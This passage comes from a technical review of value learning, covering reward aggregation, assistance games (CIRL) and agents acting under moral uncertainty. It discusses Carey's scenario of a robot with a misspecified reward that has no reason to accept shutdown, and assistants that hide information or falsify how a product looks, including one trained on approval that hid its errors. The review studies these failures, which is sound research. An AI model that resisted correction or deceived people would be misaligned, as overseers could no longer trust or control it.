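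To combine people's rewards, the agent first has to keep a separate belief about each person's reward. This stops it from treating a dissenter as a faulty reporter of the majority's view, and lets it ask each person about their own priorities. The main difficulty is collecting enough answers from everyone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a way to reduce how many answers each new person must give. A system learns a small set of basic reward functions from many people, then represents each new person's reward as a weighted mixture of them. It can estimate those few weights from very few comparisons. This depends on the basic functions covering what the new person cares about, which is least likely for someone with unusual values.

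Separate beliefs don't determine what the agent should do when people want different things. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* passes the individual rankings to a voting rule, which avoids comparing the strength of people's preferences. The main objections are that voting therefore ignores how strongly people feel, and that reasonable voting rules can produce different results. In the household example, the Copeland rule selects vacuuming and the Borda count selects sweeping from the same three-way rankings.

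Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single reward function can represent such a cycle, because it would have to give A a higher number than itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that, under general preferences, the chance of a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. The chance depends heavily on the assumptions about people and options. If a very large crowd ranks only three options at random, a cycle appears about 9% of the time. No cycle can appear in a household with only two kinds of people when one kind is in the majority.

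*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists further risks when developers pool people's feedback. Averaging may dilute what a large group strongly wants or erase rare but important preferences, and people who understand the pooling rule can manipulate it through the labels and comparisons they provide. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) offer training objectives that each correspond to a different classical voting rule, so a developer can choose a rule for its known properties instead of getting the Borda count by default. No objective has every desirable property, so the developer also has to decide which kind of unfairness would be worst in their case.

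## What do assistance games add?

A robot with one owner doesn't need a voting rule, but it still needs an observation model. In the models so far, the designer specifies the owner's habits in advance and treats them as fixed. But an owner who knows that the robot is learning may behave differently, for instance by sweeping slowly where the robot can see. An assistance game makes the owner's choice of how to behave part of the problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced this version of the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, or CIRL.

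Assistance games were designed to repair two faults in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches a person's morning routine and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second fault is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, and someone who makes coffee that way never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

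### Two players and one reward

In the hallway, the game would have these elements:

- S, the states of the world, such as how dirty the floor is and whether the child is asleep
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given what both of them do
- Θ, the possible values of a fixed parameter θ, such as "speed" and "sleep"
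- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), a single reward that both players receive
- P₀(s₀, θ), the starting probabilities of states and parameters, which both players know
- γ, the discount factor

At the start, only the human learns θ. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the rewards, which would reveal θ.

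Like Abel and colleagues' agent, this robot doesn't know the reward, which is fixed, and it asks questions only because an answer may lead to a better action. But the designer of their agent has to supply the probability of each answer, whereas solving the assistance game determines the human's policy along with the robot's.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already proposed an intermediate model, the hidden-goal MDP, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). A person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and takes turns with an assistant that sees everything except the goal. The person follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one. In two game-like tests with human participants and one with real computer folders, assistants built this way substantially reduced people's work.

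| | Ethical POMDP | Hidden-goal MDP | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | The ethical reward, and perhaps other facts | The person's goal | The person's reward |
| What the person does | Answers questions | Acts by a fixed policy | Chooses a policy that suits the robot's |
| Where the model of the person comes from | The designer | The designer, or data about the person | Solving the game |
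| Does the person teach? | Only if the designer assumes it | Only if the fixed policy includes it | Yes, when it raises the shared reward |

If the human's policy is fixed, the robot's problem is an ordinary POMDP with that policy as its observation model. The game therefore keeps the hidden-reward design and adds a theory of how the robot should interpret a person's behaviour when that person wants it to understand the reward.

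Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game also reduces to a POMDP with one decision-maker. An imaginary coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule for turning θ into an action. The robot then needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. But the coordinator chooses both players' policies before the human learns θ, and, as they acknowledge, nobody can program the human to follow one.

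### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot considers every value equally likely. The person goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Someone who thinks only of their own two items makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 1/2. It will get no more evidence, so it acts on the average, 1/4, and makes 90 staples. If θ is really 0.49, those are worth 45.9, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips would have been worth 50.

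A person who anticipates the robot compares the totals instead.

| The person makes | The robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each gives the highest total value when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). At θ = 0.49, the person gives up 0.02 in value on their own items, and the robot's output is worth 4.1 more.

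This gives the robot more information because the person now uses all three actions. If the person only ever made two staples or two paperclips, the robot could learn only which side of 1/2 θ is on. The robot also needs to know whether θ is close enough to 1/2 for a mixed batch to be best. Someone acting alone almost never has a reason to make one of each, so the person can use that choice to signal that it is.

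Going by the paper's numbers, teaching raises the expected total only slightly here, from 69 to about 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would reach 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of a small loss. The example is more useful for showing that the usual assumption undermines itself, because people whose robot expects them to demonstrate as though alone do better by demonstrating differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

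### Demonstrations that teach

One experiment compared two kinds of demonstrator using a robot on a grid, where rewards depended on how close the robot was to certain landmarks. In the first half of each trial, a simulated human steered the robot while it watched. In the second half, the robot acted alone from a random starting point. The first kind of demonstrator collected as much reward as possible. In an example with two good areas, it went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the best spot was. The second kind, a teaching demonstrator, visited both areas to show the robot that both were good.

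To find such a path, the teaching algorithm first calculates how much time the robot would expect a person with the true reward to spend near each landmark. It then looks for a single path that roughly matches those times without losing too much reward.

Across 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 landmarks, the robot did better after teaching on all three measures. It lost less reward, predicted behaviour closer to what the true reward would produce, and inferred numbers closer to the true ones. A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be. The robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting, since it learns less from a path if it expects the teacher to be either random or perfect.

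The teacher in these trials was an algorithm with an exact model of how the robot learned. The results are good evidence that teaching would help, but not that people teach this way.

### Learning and acting in one policy

The hidden-goal and CIRL models also changed how some researchers think a helpful system should be organised. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) set out to explain why these existing models were so attractive, according to its first author, Rohin Shah, on the podcast TalkRL. He contrasted the models with systems that use one module to work out what people want and another to do it. An assistance game has one policy for both jobs, so the robot can choose its actions in light of what it may learn later.

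Suppose the hallway robot's owner is away for one more time step, and toys cover the floor that somebody has to clear before the robot can vacuum or sweep. A robot that must finish learning before it acts will wait, ask, clear the toys and then clean. A robot with a single policy for learning and acting clears the toys first, because this helps under both candidate rewards, then asks when the owner returns and cleans. If a reliable answer makes the cleaning worth 9 on average and the discount factor is 0.9, the first plan is worth about 6.6 and the second about 7.3.

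A robot that learns the reward before it starts work also has to guess which questions will matter. It must either ask in advance about broken jars, muddy boots and everything else it might find in a hallway, or start work without those answers. A robot that can ask while it works needs to ask about a broken jar only if it finds one. People who give feedback in advance also have to guess what will be useful. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) points out that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training, when the human knows least about what would help the agent.

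*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the argument to coding assistants that autocomplete. These assistants predict what the user would do next, but a good assistant should complement the user's work, not just do the same thing sooner.

If the model of the person is right and computation is unlimited, a single policy that both learns and acts can never do worse than a two-stage one, because it could always learn first and act afterwards. Separate modules still have a practical advantage, since developers can inspect the learned reward before anything acts on it.

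### When the person plays differently

The solution to an assistance game is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, but the person a robot meets may not follow the human's policy. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether a designer who doesn't know if people are teaching the robot should assume that they are, or take them literally, as though they were acting alone. They prove that the literal assumption is more robust to a wrong model of the human in any game with a shared payoff. Their experiments with human data support this result.

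*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) is more favourable to robots that expect to be taught. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each will add one more. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

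Suppose the robot starts by giving the wide shape a probability of 0.2. The person wants the wide shape and places a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone building the wide shape would always place the block there, and someone building the tall shape would do so half the time. Its probability for the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape. The person therefore can't get the wide shape built with either move. This happens whenever the starting probability is below 1/3, however rational the robot thinks people are.

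Lazarski and Fernández Fisac break the tie with one more round of reasoning. Suppose a person wants the tall shape and has a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Either placement is correct, but a block on top rules out the wide shape and makes a mistake less likely, so the person has a slight reason to build upwards. A robot that knows this can take a block on top to mean "tall" and a block at the side to mean "wide", and so can infer the shape from one move.

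Their payoffs make it possible to check what happens when the two sides don't match. These are the average scores with a starting probability of 0.2 for the wide shape:

| | The person acts as though alone | The person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot that expects teaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The calculation supports both papers. The literal robot is safer with a stranger, since the robot that expects to be taught misreads half the people who want the tall shape. At these odds, expecting to be taught is better only if more than half of people teach. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac care about control as well as the average result. Their robot lets a person who knows the convention choose either shape, whatever the robot believed beforehand, and a literal robot doesn't.

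The method finds an optimal solution only if each goal has its own distinguishing actions and people lose no reward by signalling their goal. The office-supplies game meets neither condition, because θ has infinitely many values while the person has only three actions, and a person with θ = 0.49 must give up 0.02 in reward to make the mixed pair. The method also needs people to act on very slight advantages. The more reliable the imagined literal robot is, the less reason there is to add further levels of reasoning on top of it.

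Sometimes the person doesn't yet know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies simulated people who are still learning which of several options is most rewarding while an assistant tries to help. An assistant that modelled their learning reduced their losses in most cases, but one that assumed they already knew the best option and only occasionally chose wrongly could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

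Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that in this setting the pair can learn as well as possible if the person treats each choice purely as a coded message about what they have seen. If the robot decodes the messages by a different scheme, the pair can do arbitrarily badly. One way to avoid relying on an agreed code is to let the pair adapt over many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues judge their algorithms for this against the best joint policy in hindsight.

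### A reward outside the candidates

A robot can't recognise a reward it has ruled out, however well people communicate it. A robot that is uncertain about the reward is supposed to accept being switched off, because an instruction to stop is evidence that its plan is bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the robot's incentive to accept this.

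The hallway robot could fail in this way if its designer left "sleep" out of the candidates and all the others favoured vacuuming. When the owner shouted "stop", the robot could interpret the order only as a mistake, and would have no reason to obey. Carey therefore argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. This protection is unnecessary if the designer gets all the candidates and probabilities right, but the designer can't easily know whether they are right.

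More feedback may not correct the error. Hadfield-Menell analyses a robot that follows a person's orders but may disobey when it estimates that another action would be better. It must sometimes disobey to improve on the person's own choices. But if its model leaves out something the person cares about, there will always be some probability that it chooses a worse action than it could have.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an assistant that doesn't infer a reward function. It instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, roughly how much influence their actions have over what happens. This removes the risk of inferring a slightly wrong reward function, but the assistant can't tell which kinds of influence the person would be glad to give up, because it never infers what they want.

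### Hiding things from the person

In CIRL, both players see the whole state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and studies whether an assistant that shares the person's reward would ever restrict what the person sees.

In an assistance game, the optimal assistant often reveals information to the person rather than hiding it. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine with logging off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person shouldn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore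 turns logging on, even though the log will show its errors. The assistant that Lang and colleagues described was trained on people's approval and learned to hide its errors.

But Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for an assistant to hide information. One is that it may know something it can't say. Suppose a person is choosing between several versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides information, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. The paper proves that some optimal pair of policies always avoids hiding information when the person's knowledge of the assistant's policy is taken into account, and that the assistant doesn't need to delete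 anything if it has a free, reliable channel to the person.

The assistant may also benefit from learning what the person likes. In another example, a person cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about its brand. Both available machines are built for ordinary processors. An honest display would reveal only the brand preference, so the assistant makes one machine look as if it were built for graphics processors and observes which one the person chooses, so that it can make better choices for them later. Most people would call this lying, and it is optimal only if the person always picks the option that looks best at the time. The assistant never needs to do this if the two can communicate freely.

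The third reason an assistant might withhold information is human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual says which is better and by how much, while a summary says only which is better. With Boltzmann-rational choices and β = 1, the person gets about 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the manual. The summary does better because the formula makes people more error-prone when less is at stake, and a person who reads only the summary can't tell when the stakes are low. Emmons and colleagues instead attribute the result to people misreading long documents, but the calculation doesn't include length. An assistant could therefore withhold information because of a quirk in its model of human error, and telling the person more wouldn't remove the incentive.

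Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game in which a product's value has two parts. The person sees one part, and the assistant sees the other for some of the products. The assistant can act only by hiding products, which steers the person away from bad ones but wastes what the person knows about the hidden products. The assistant had a stronger incentive to hide products when it had more information that the person lacked.

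*AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception. The claim is fair when the comparison is with training on approval, where the assistant can gain at the person's expense. An assistant in an assistance game has no such motive, but it may still mislead a person for that person's benefit if communication is poor or its model of them is crude.

### A person's reward and the ethical reward

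A designer can let Abel and colleagues' θ stand for any ethical view, but in an assistance game θ is what the human wants. In the hallway example, the child's sleep counts only as far as the owner cares about it, so if the owner truly doesn't mind waking the child, the robot's best policy is to vacuum.

The human also can't be wrong about θ, because the game begins by revealing it to them. The forum post *learning known information when the information is not* objects that nobody knows their own reward function in this sense. People have clear preferences within partial, simplified pictures of the world, and somebody has to construct a single reward from those preferences. The post accepts that the assumption is good enough for designing many useful systems, but warns that it can cause serious harm because it is false. The robot might treat an offhand remark about a familiar situation as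 a considered view about an unfamiliar one.

Even an accurate inference may be a poor guide to what is right. On TalkRL, Shah discussed a robot that infers people's priorities from how they have left the world. It would see ships and trucks full of food and conclude that people care about eating. If it assumed that people were roughly rational, it might also conclude that Western countries care only a little about hunger elsewhere, because they spend so little on relieving it. Shah thought this was in some sense an accurate reading of what those countries do, but maybe not what we wanted the robot to learn.

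A designer could add a second hidden parameter for what is right and keep θ for what the person wants. The person's behaviour would still be evidence only about θ, unless the designer also specified how likely people are to want what is right. Shah's example suggests that this likelihood varies widely from one subject to another.

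## Can rival ethical views be weighed on one scale?

If a designer adds a hidden parameter for what is right, the agent has to average rewards from rival ethical views. The average makes sense only if a point of reward under one view is worth the same as a point under another, and nothing in the POMDP ensures this.

### The exchange rate in Cake or Death

In Cake or Death, an agent that can't ask and gives each view a probability of 0.5 has an expected score of 1.5 points for killing and 0.5 for baking. It prefers killing only because the designer awarded a full point per death under the view that favours death. At a quarter of a point per death, the expected score for killing would be 0.375 and the agent would bake. The view itself would be the same, since an agent certain of it would make the same choices at either rate.

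Letting the agent ask which view is correct makes the problem of comparing the views less visible but doesn't remove it. A free and truthful answer is worth having at any exchange rate between the views, because the agent can then follow one view alone. But the rate still determines how much the agent will give up for that answer, which is 0.5 points with the original rewards and 0.375 with the smaller ones. If the answer might be wrong, the agent still has to weigh the two views against each other after hearing it.

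Feedback about which view is right doesn't fix the exchange rate between views. A truthful programmer says "death" if death is right, whether a death is worth one point or a quarter, so the agent can't distinguish the two versions however many answers it gets. The Boltzmann-rational model doesn't solve this problem. It links the size of a reward to how rarely people choose against it, which measures how consistently people act on a view. If careful people tended to hold one view and careless people the other, the model would inflate the rewards of the careful people's view.

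Another kind of question could fix the rate. The agent could ask people how sure someone should be that cake is right before baking. A person who answers 75% treats three deaths, if death is right, as mattering three times as much as a cake, if cake is right. A person who answers 50% treats them as equal. However, these answers describe each person's own tradeoff between the views, and neither view implies a tradeoff.

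### Maximising expected choice-worthiness

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, designed agents for theories that may have no common unit. They give each theory i a choice-worthiness function Wᵢ, which scores steps as a reward function would, and a credence Cᵢ, the degree of belief that the agent or its designer has in the theory. The simplest rule is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which means using the reward

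R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the next state. An agent with a belief over candidate rewards does the same thing once it expects no more evidence.

The main test is a grid version of the trolley problem. A trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can reach a switch that diverts it onto one bystander. Switching scores −1 under both theories. Doing nothing scores −X under the utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, and 0 under the deontological theory, which counts only harm that the agent causes.

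With equal credences in utilitarianism and deontology, the agent switches if X is more than 2. If the designer multiplies the deontological scores by 10, the agent switches only if X is more than 11. With five people on the track, this change raises the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching from 0.2 to about 0.71. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that no fact makes either scale the correct one, because utilitarianism counts people harmed while deontology measures the agent's responsibility for harm.

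### Letting the theories vote

They propose instead that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it uses. They call this proportional say and test two voting systems based on it.

Nash voting trains a separate learner for each theory and gives every learner the same budget of votes. At every step, each learner casts some of its votes for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total.

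In variance voting, the theories can't vote tactically, because the system calculates their votes:

voteᵢ(s, a) = Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total choice-worthiness that theory i assigns to taking action a in state s and then following the agent's actual policy. μᵢ(s) is the average of these values over all actions in state s, and σᵢ measures their typical spread in the states the agent visits. Dividing by σᵢ cancels the units, so multiplying every deontological score by 10 no longer has an effect.

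| Situation | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One trolley problem | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | The agent switches more readily as X grows |
| The agent can also push a large man onto the track, and the switch now diverts the trolley onto two people | The agent pushes the man or does nothing | The agent switches, as a compromise, when credences are close |
| The agent can also press a "doomsday" button that both theories rank last | No effect | The agent does nothing in many cases where it used to switch |

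Nash voting is insensitive to the stakes because each theory puts its whole voting budget on the action it ranks highest, even if the margin is small. Nash voting did somewhat better when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, because a theory could then gain by saving votes.

In variance voting, the doomsday button weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else because it widens the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological ones. In a one-step version of the problem, simpler than the grid, with ten people on the track, adding the button raises the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching from about 0.37 to about 0.78, even though nobody wants to press it.

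The range of situations the agent expects has a similar effect. In the same one-step version without the button, and with equal credences, an agent that expects X to lie anywhere between 1 and 10 switches when X is above about 6. If it expects X to go up to 100, it switches only above about 58. Variance voting therefore still uses an exchange rate, which it calculates from the options and situations the designer includes.

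Ecoffet and Lehman trace such defects to Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which a deterministic voting system that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let a single voter dictate the result. Choosing a theory at random at each step, in proportion to credence, avoids the theorem but is dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favoured some catastrophe, the agent would eventually act on it.

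Planning over several steps creates a further difficulty. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's grids, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. If the utilitarian theory's value for lying is calculated as though that theory will also control the next step, the theory can win the vote to lie and then lose the vote to push, so the agent lies without achieving anything. Ecoffet and Lehman prevent this by calculating each theory's values from what the agent will do next, given all the votes.

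Their experiments illustrate how the systems behave but don't measure it precisely. They trained each variant once, and where training was unstable they chose the plot they judged most representative of the outcome. They also fixed the credences in advance and left to later work the question of how an agent could revise them from experience.

A designer could still use variance voting in an agent that learns. If σᵢ stays fixed, dividing by it only rescales each candidate reward, and an ordinary POMDP solver can use the rescaled rewards. The designer would calculate σᵢ once, from a chosen set of reference situations, and would have to justify that choice. If the agent recalculated σᵢ whenever its beliefs changed, learning would alter its objective, and Good's proof that free information can't hurt would no longer apply.

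### Ranking theories instead of weighing them

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, avoid a common scale by comparing plans only within each theory. They build on the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, in which people imagine looking back on a decision after each of its possible outcomes. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will have reason to regret missing the chance to save lives, but it won't have reason to regret trying the research and failing, because it accepted a reasonable risk.

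The planner counts an outcome against a plan if, under some theory, another plan could have turned out better and had better prospects beforehand. It adds up the probability of such outcomes under each theory, sums these across theories, and chooses the plan with the lowest total. Kolker and colleagues call this total the plan's non-acceptability. Designers can also rank the theories, and a lower-ranked theory then can't count against a plan that is better than the alternative under a higher-ranked one.

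One test of the planner used a dilemma about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. For every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance.

| Theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
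| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both ranked equally, with an equally ranked ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

When a theory that permits stealing with compensation replaced the ban, Hal left as much money as he could and the non-acceptability fell to 0.147. Carla's welfare also ranked below Hal's in that run, so the compensation may not account for the whole drop.

The main weakness of this approach is that it ignores how much is at stake. In the trolley problem with equally ranked theories, the utilitarian theory counts against doing nothing and the deontological theory counts against switching, so they tie whether there are two people on the track or two thousand. Two almost identical versions of deontology would also count as two separate theories.

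Ranks are also a poor fit for an agent that learns from feedback. They aren't probabilities, so the agent can't update them with Bayes' rule, and a person's answer can't make the agent slightly more confident in one theory.

### Credences that change with the action

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) keep credences but adjust them to the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot calculates that the insulin will save more lives, but it has too little time and computing power to forecast reliably how long the blockade will last.

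The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Because the forecast matters only for the left room, Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 for that room and rescale, which reduces it to about 0.13. It stays at 0.6 for the right room. The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room scores 0 and 3. The right room therefore has the higher credence-weighted score, 1.2 compared with about 0.13.

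The right room would also have won without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, because it scores 3 points under deontology. If it scored 1 point, the right room would win only with the adjustment. How much the context matters therefore depends on the units.

The method can also make the robot choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Szabo and Modgil show this with two versions of utilitarianism, one scoring the left room at 1 and the right at 0, the other scoring them at 4 and 3. Both rank the left room higher. But in the version with the higher scores, the right room is evaluated with a simple rule about saving lives. Because that rule needs little computation, the version's credence for that room rises from 0.4 to 0.87. The right room then has a credence-weighted score of 2.61, compared with 2.2 for the left, so the robot chooses the right room.

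Szabo and Modgil don't think this is a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

For an agent with a hidden ethical reward, though, letting credences shift with the action is a fault. The robot's choice of room doesn't affect which ethical view is right, so conservation of expected ethics, which ruled out riggable learning, also rules out these shifts. The robot's poor forecast reflects uncertainty about an ordinary fact, so it should change how many lives the insulin is expected to save, but not the robot's credence in utilitarianism.

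Szabo and Modgil could reply that they use credence to mean the share of people who support a theory, adjusted for how well the theory suits the situation. That definition is coherent, but credence is then no longer the probability that the theory is right.

### What is the hidden variable?

The disagreement about credence raises the question of what an agent's ethical probabilities refer to. In Armstrong's formula, the designer's learning rule defines which utility function is "correct". He noted that a moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, might prefer to assign a probability to the utility function itself. He didn't, because an agent can have any motivation and could ignore the true morality even if there were one.

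A designer could also let θ, the hidden ethical reward, stand for a moral truth or for one person's considered view. The choice determines what the agent should accept as evidence.

| What θ stands for | What counts as evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A moral truth | Arguments, careful judgements, and agreement between people who reasoned independently | Nobody can test the observation model on cases where the truth is known |
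| One person's considered view | What that person says and does, with more weight on calm and informed answers | The person may have no settled view, and everyone else matters only as far as that person cares |
| Whatever the learning rule calls correct | Only what the rule lists | The agent can't learn that the rule is a bad one |

The hallway robot's choice can depend on what θ represents. Suppose it starts by giving speed and sleep a probability of 0.5 each, and its owner says "speed". If the owner's word settles the matter, the robot becomes certain of speed and vacuums. If θ is the owner's considered view and such answers are right nine times in ten, the probability of sleep falls to 0.1 and the robot still vacuums. But if θ is a moral truth, the designer may think that owners judge a child's interests correctly only seven times in ten. The probability of sleep is then 0.3, above the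 0.25 at which sweeping becomes better, so the robot sweeps despite the owner's answer.

How an agent should treat a stranger's argument also depends on the reading. If a paediatrician explains why naps matter, an agent looking for a moral truth should take the explanation into account directly. An agent looking for the owner's considered view should ask whether the explanation would persuade the owner. An agent that follows a rule about the owner's typed answers should ignore it.

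What θ represents also affects how the units of rival theories can be compared. If θ is one person's view, the agent can ask that person about tradeoffs. If θ is defined by a rule, the designer can choose the units. The problem is hardest if θ is a moral truth, because the agent then needs a fact about how the units compare, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that for some theories no such fact exists. They still suggest a research programme based on the assumption that a common scale exists but is hard to find. Researchers would infer the scale from what people recommend when they are unsure which theory is right.

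### Can anyone check a learned reward?

Some critics think a reward function is a poor way to represent ethics, whatever its units. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, direct this objection mainly at inverse reinforcement learning, but they also apply it to Abel and colleagues' proposal. They argue that people judge conduct by intentions, reasons, norms and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A robot standing in a queue should be able to explain that it wants a ticket and that people here wait their turn. A reward learned from watching queues provides neither explanation, and if the reward is wrong, the faulty part is hard to find and correct.

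Arnold and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells a trinket for 30 dollars to customers who value it at 60, with a penalty of 100 for anyone caught stealing. Stealing pays better than buying if the chance of being caught is below 30%, and a robot that learns from customers who act on this will learn to steal. They accept that other methods also learn badly from bad examples, but object that an opaque reward makes it difficult to retrain the robot afterwards by talking to it.

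Arnold and colleagues also identify norms that no reward can capture if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In their example, a robot patrols three rooms, each of which is a state. If it enters the middle room from the left, it must go on to the right, and if it enters from the right, it must go on to the left. The correct action in the middle room therefore depends on where the robot came from, but an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that takes the same action there on every visit. Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of such a policy at 50%, which is too low, because a robot that always turns right in the middle room will keep returning from the right and will be wrong on every visit after its first pass.

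In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) tested a more realistic case. A robot should care for a patient only if the patient's latest signal gave consent. In each time step, the patient has a 10% chance of signalling consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The state shows whether a signal has just arrived but not what the last one was. Over 500 trials, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned policies that took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps.

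One reply is to add the latest signal to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues object that designers can't know which parts of the past will matter until they know the norm, and that storing the whole past would make learning impossible because no state would ever recur. This is a good objection to using inverse reinforcement learning alone, but a weaker one to the approach of Abel and colleagues, whose agent keeps a belief that summarises what it has observed. If the patient's current wish is part of the hidden state, a refusal will keep affecting the belief long after the signal has passed. The designer still has to think of including that wish and to store any other facts about the past that a norm depends on.

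The complaint about opacity also depends on how the designer writes the candidates. A robot with two candidates named "speed" and "sleep" can report that it is 90% sure the owner cares most about sleep, and the owner can correct it. A neural network that outputs a score doesn't give the owner a readable statement like this to correct.

Kasenberg and colleagues favour norm inference, which searches for a sentence in a formal logic of time that explains what people do. Each sentence specifies what the robot has to remember, and people can read it. They showed that inverse reinforcement learning fails in the consent example, but their evidence for norm inference is incomplete because they didn't use it to recover the consent norm. They expected this to take a long time because the sentence is so complex. In a separate test on 50 small grids with random rewards, an agent using norm inference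 often earned almost as much as the agent it had watched.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) shows that an agent can learn explicit reasons from feedback. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. If it ignores a drowning person, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds a rule linking people in the water to a duty to rescue them. Further feedback teaches it which duty takes priority when two conflict. The judge in the prototype was a program, so the results don't show how the agent would handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback from people.

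Readable rules also have a weakness. Two of the critics, Arnold and Scheutz, argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a rigid reading of a norm often misses its spirit, and that neither logic-based nor data-based machine ethics has dealt with this. The rule against vacuuming during naps failed in this way when a jar broke in the hallway.

Designers could combine norms with a hidden reward by writing each candidate as a norm with a penalty for breaking it, and letting the agent hold probabilities over the norms. People could then read the candidates, and feedback would still shift the agent's belief. But the designer would have to decide how bad each violation is. Kasenberg and colleagues measure violations by counting the time steps that break the norm, with later steps counting for less. By that measure, caring for a patient who has refused help is as bad as neglecting one who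 has asked for it.

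## Can the decision problem be solved in practice?

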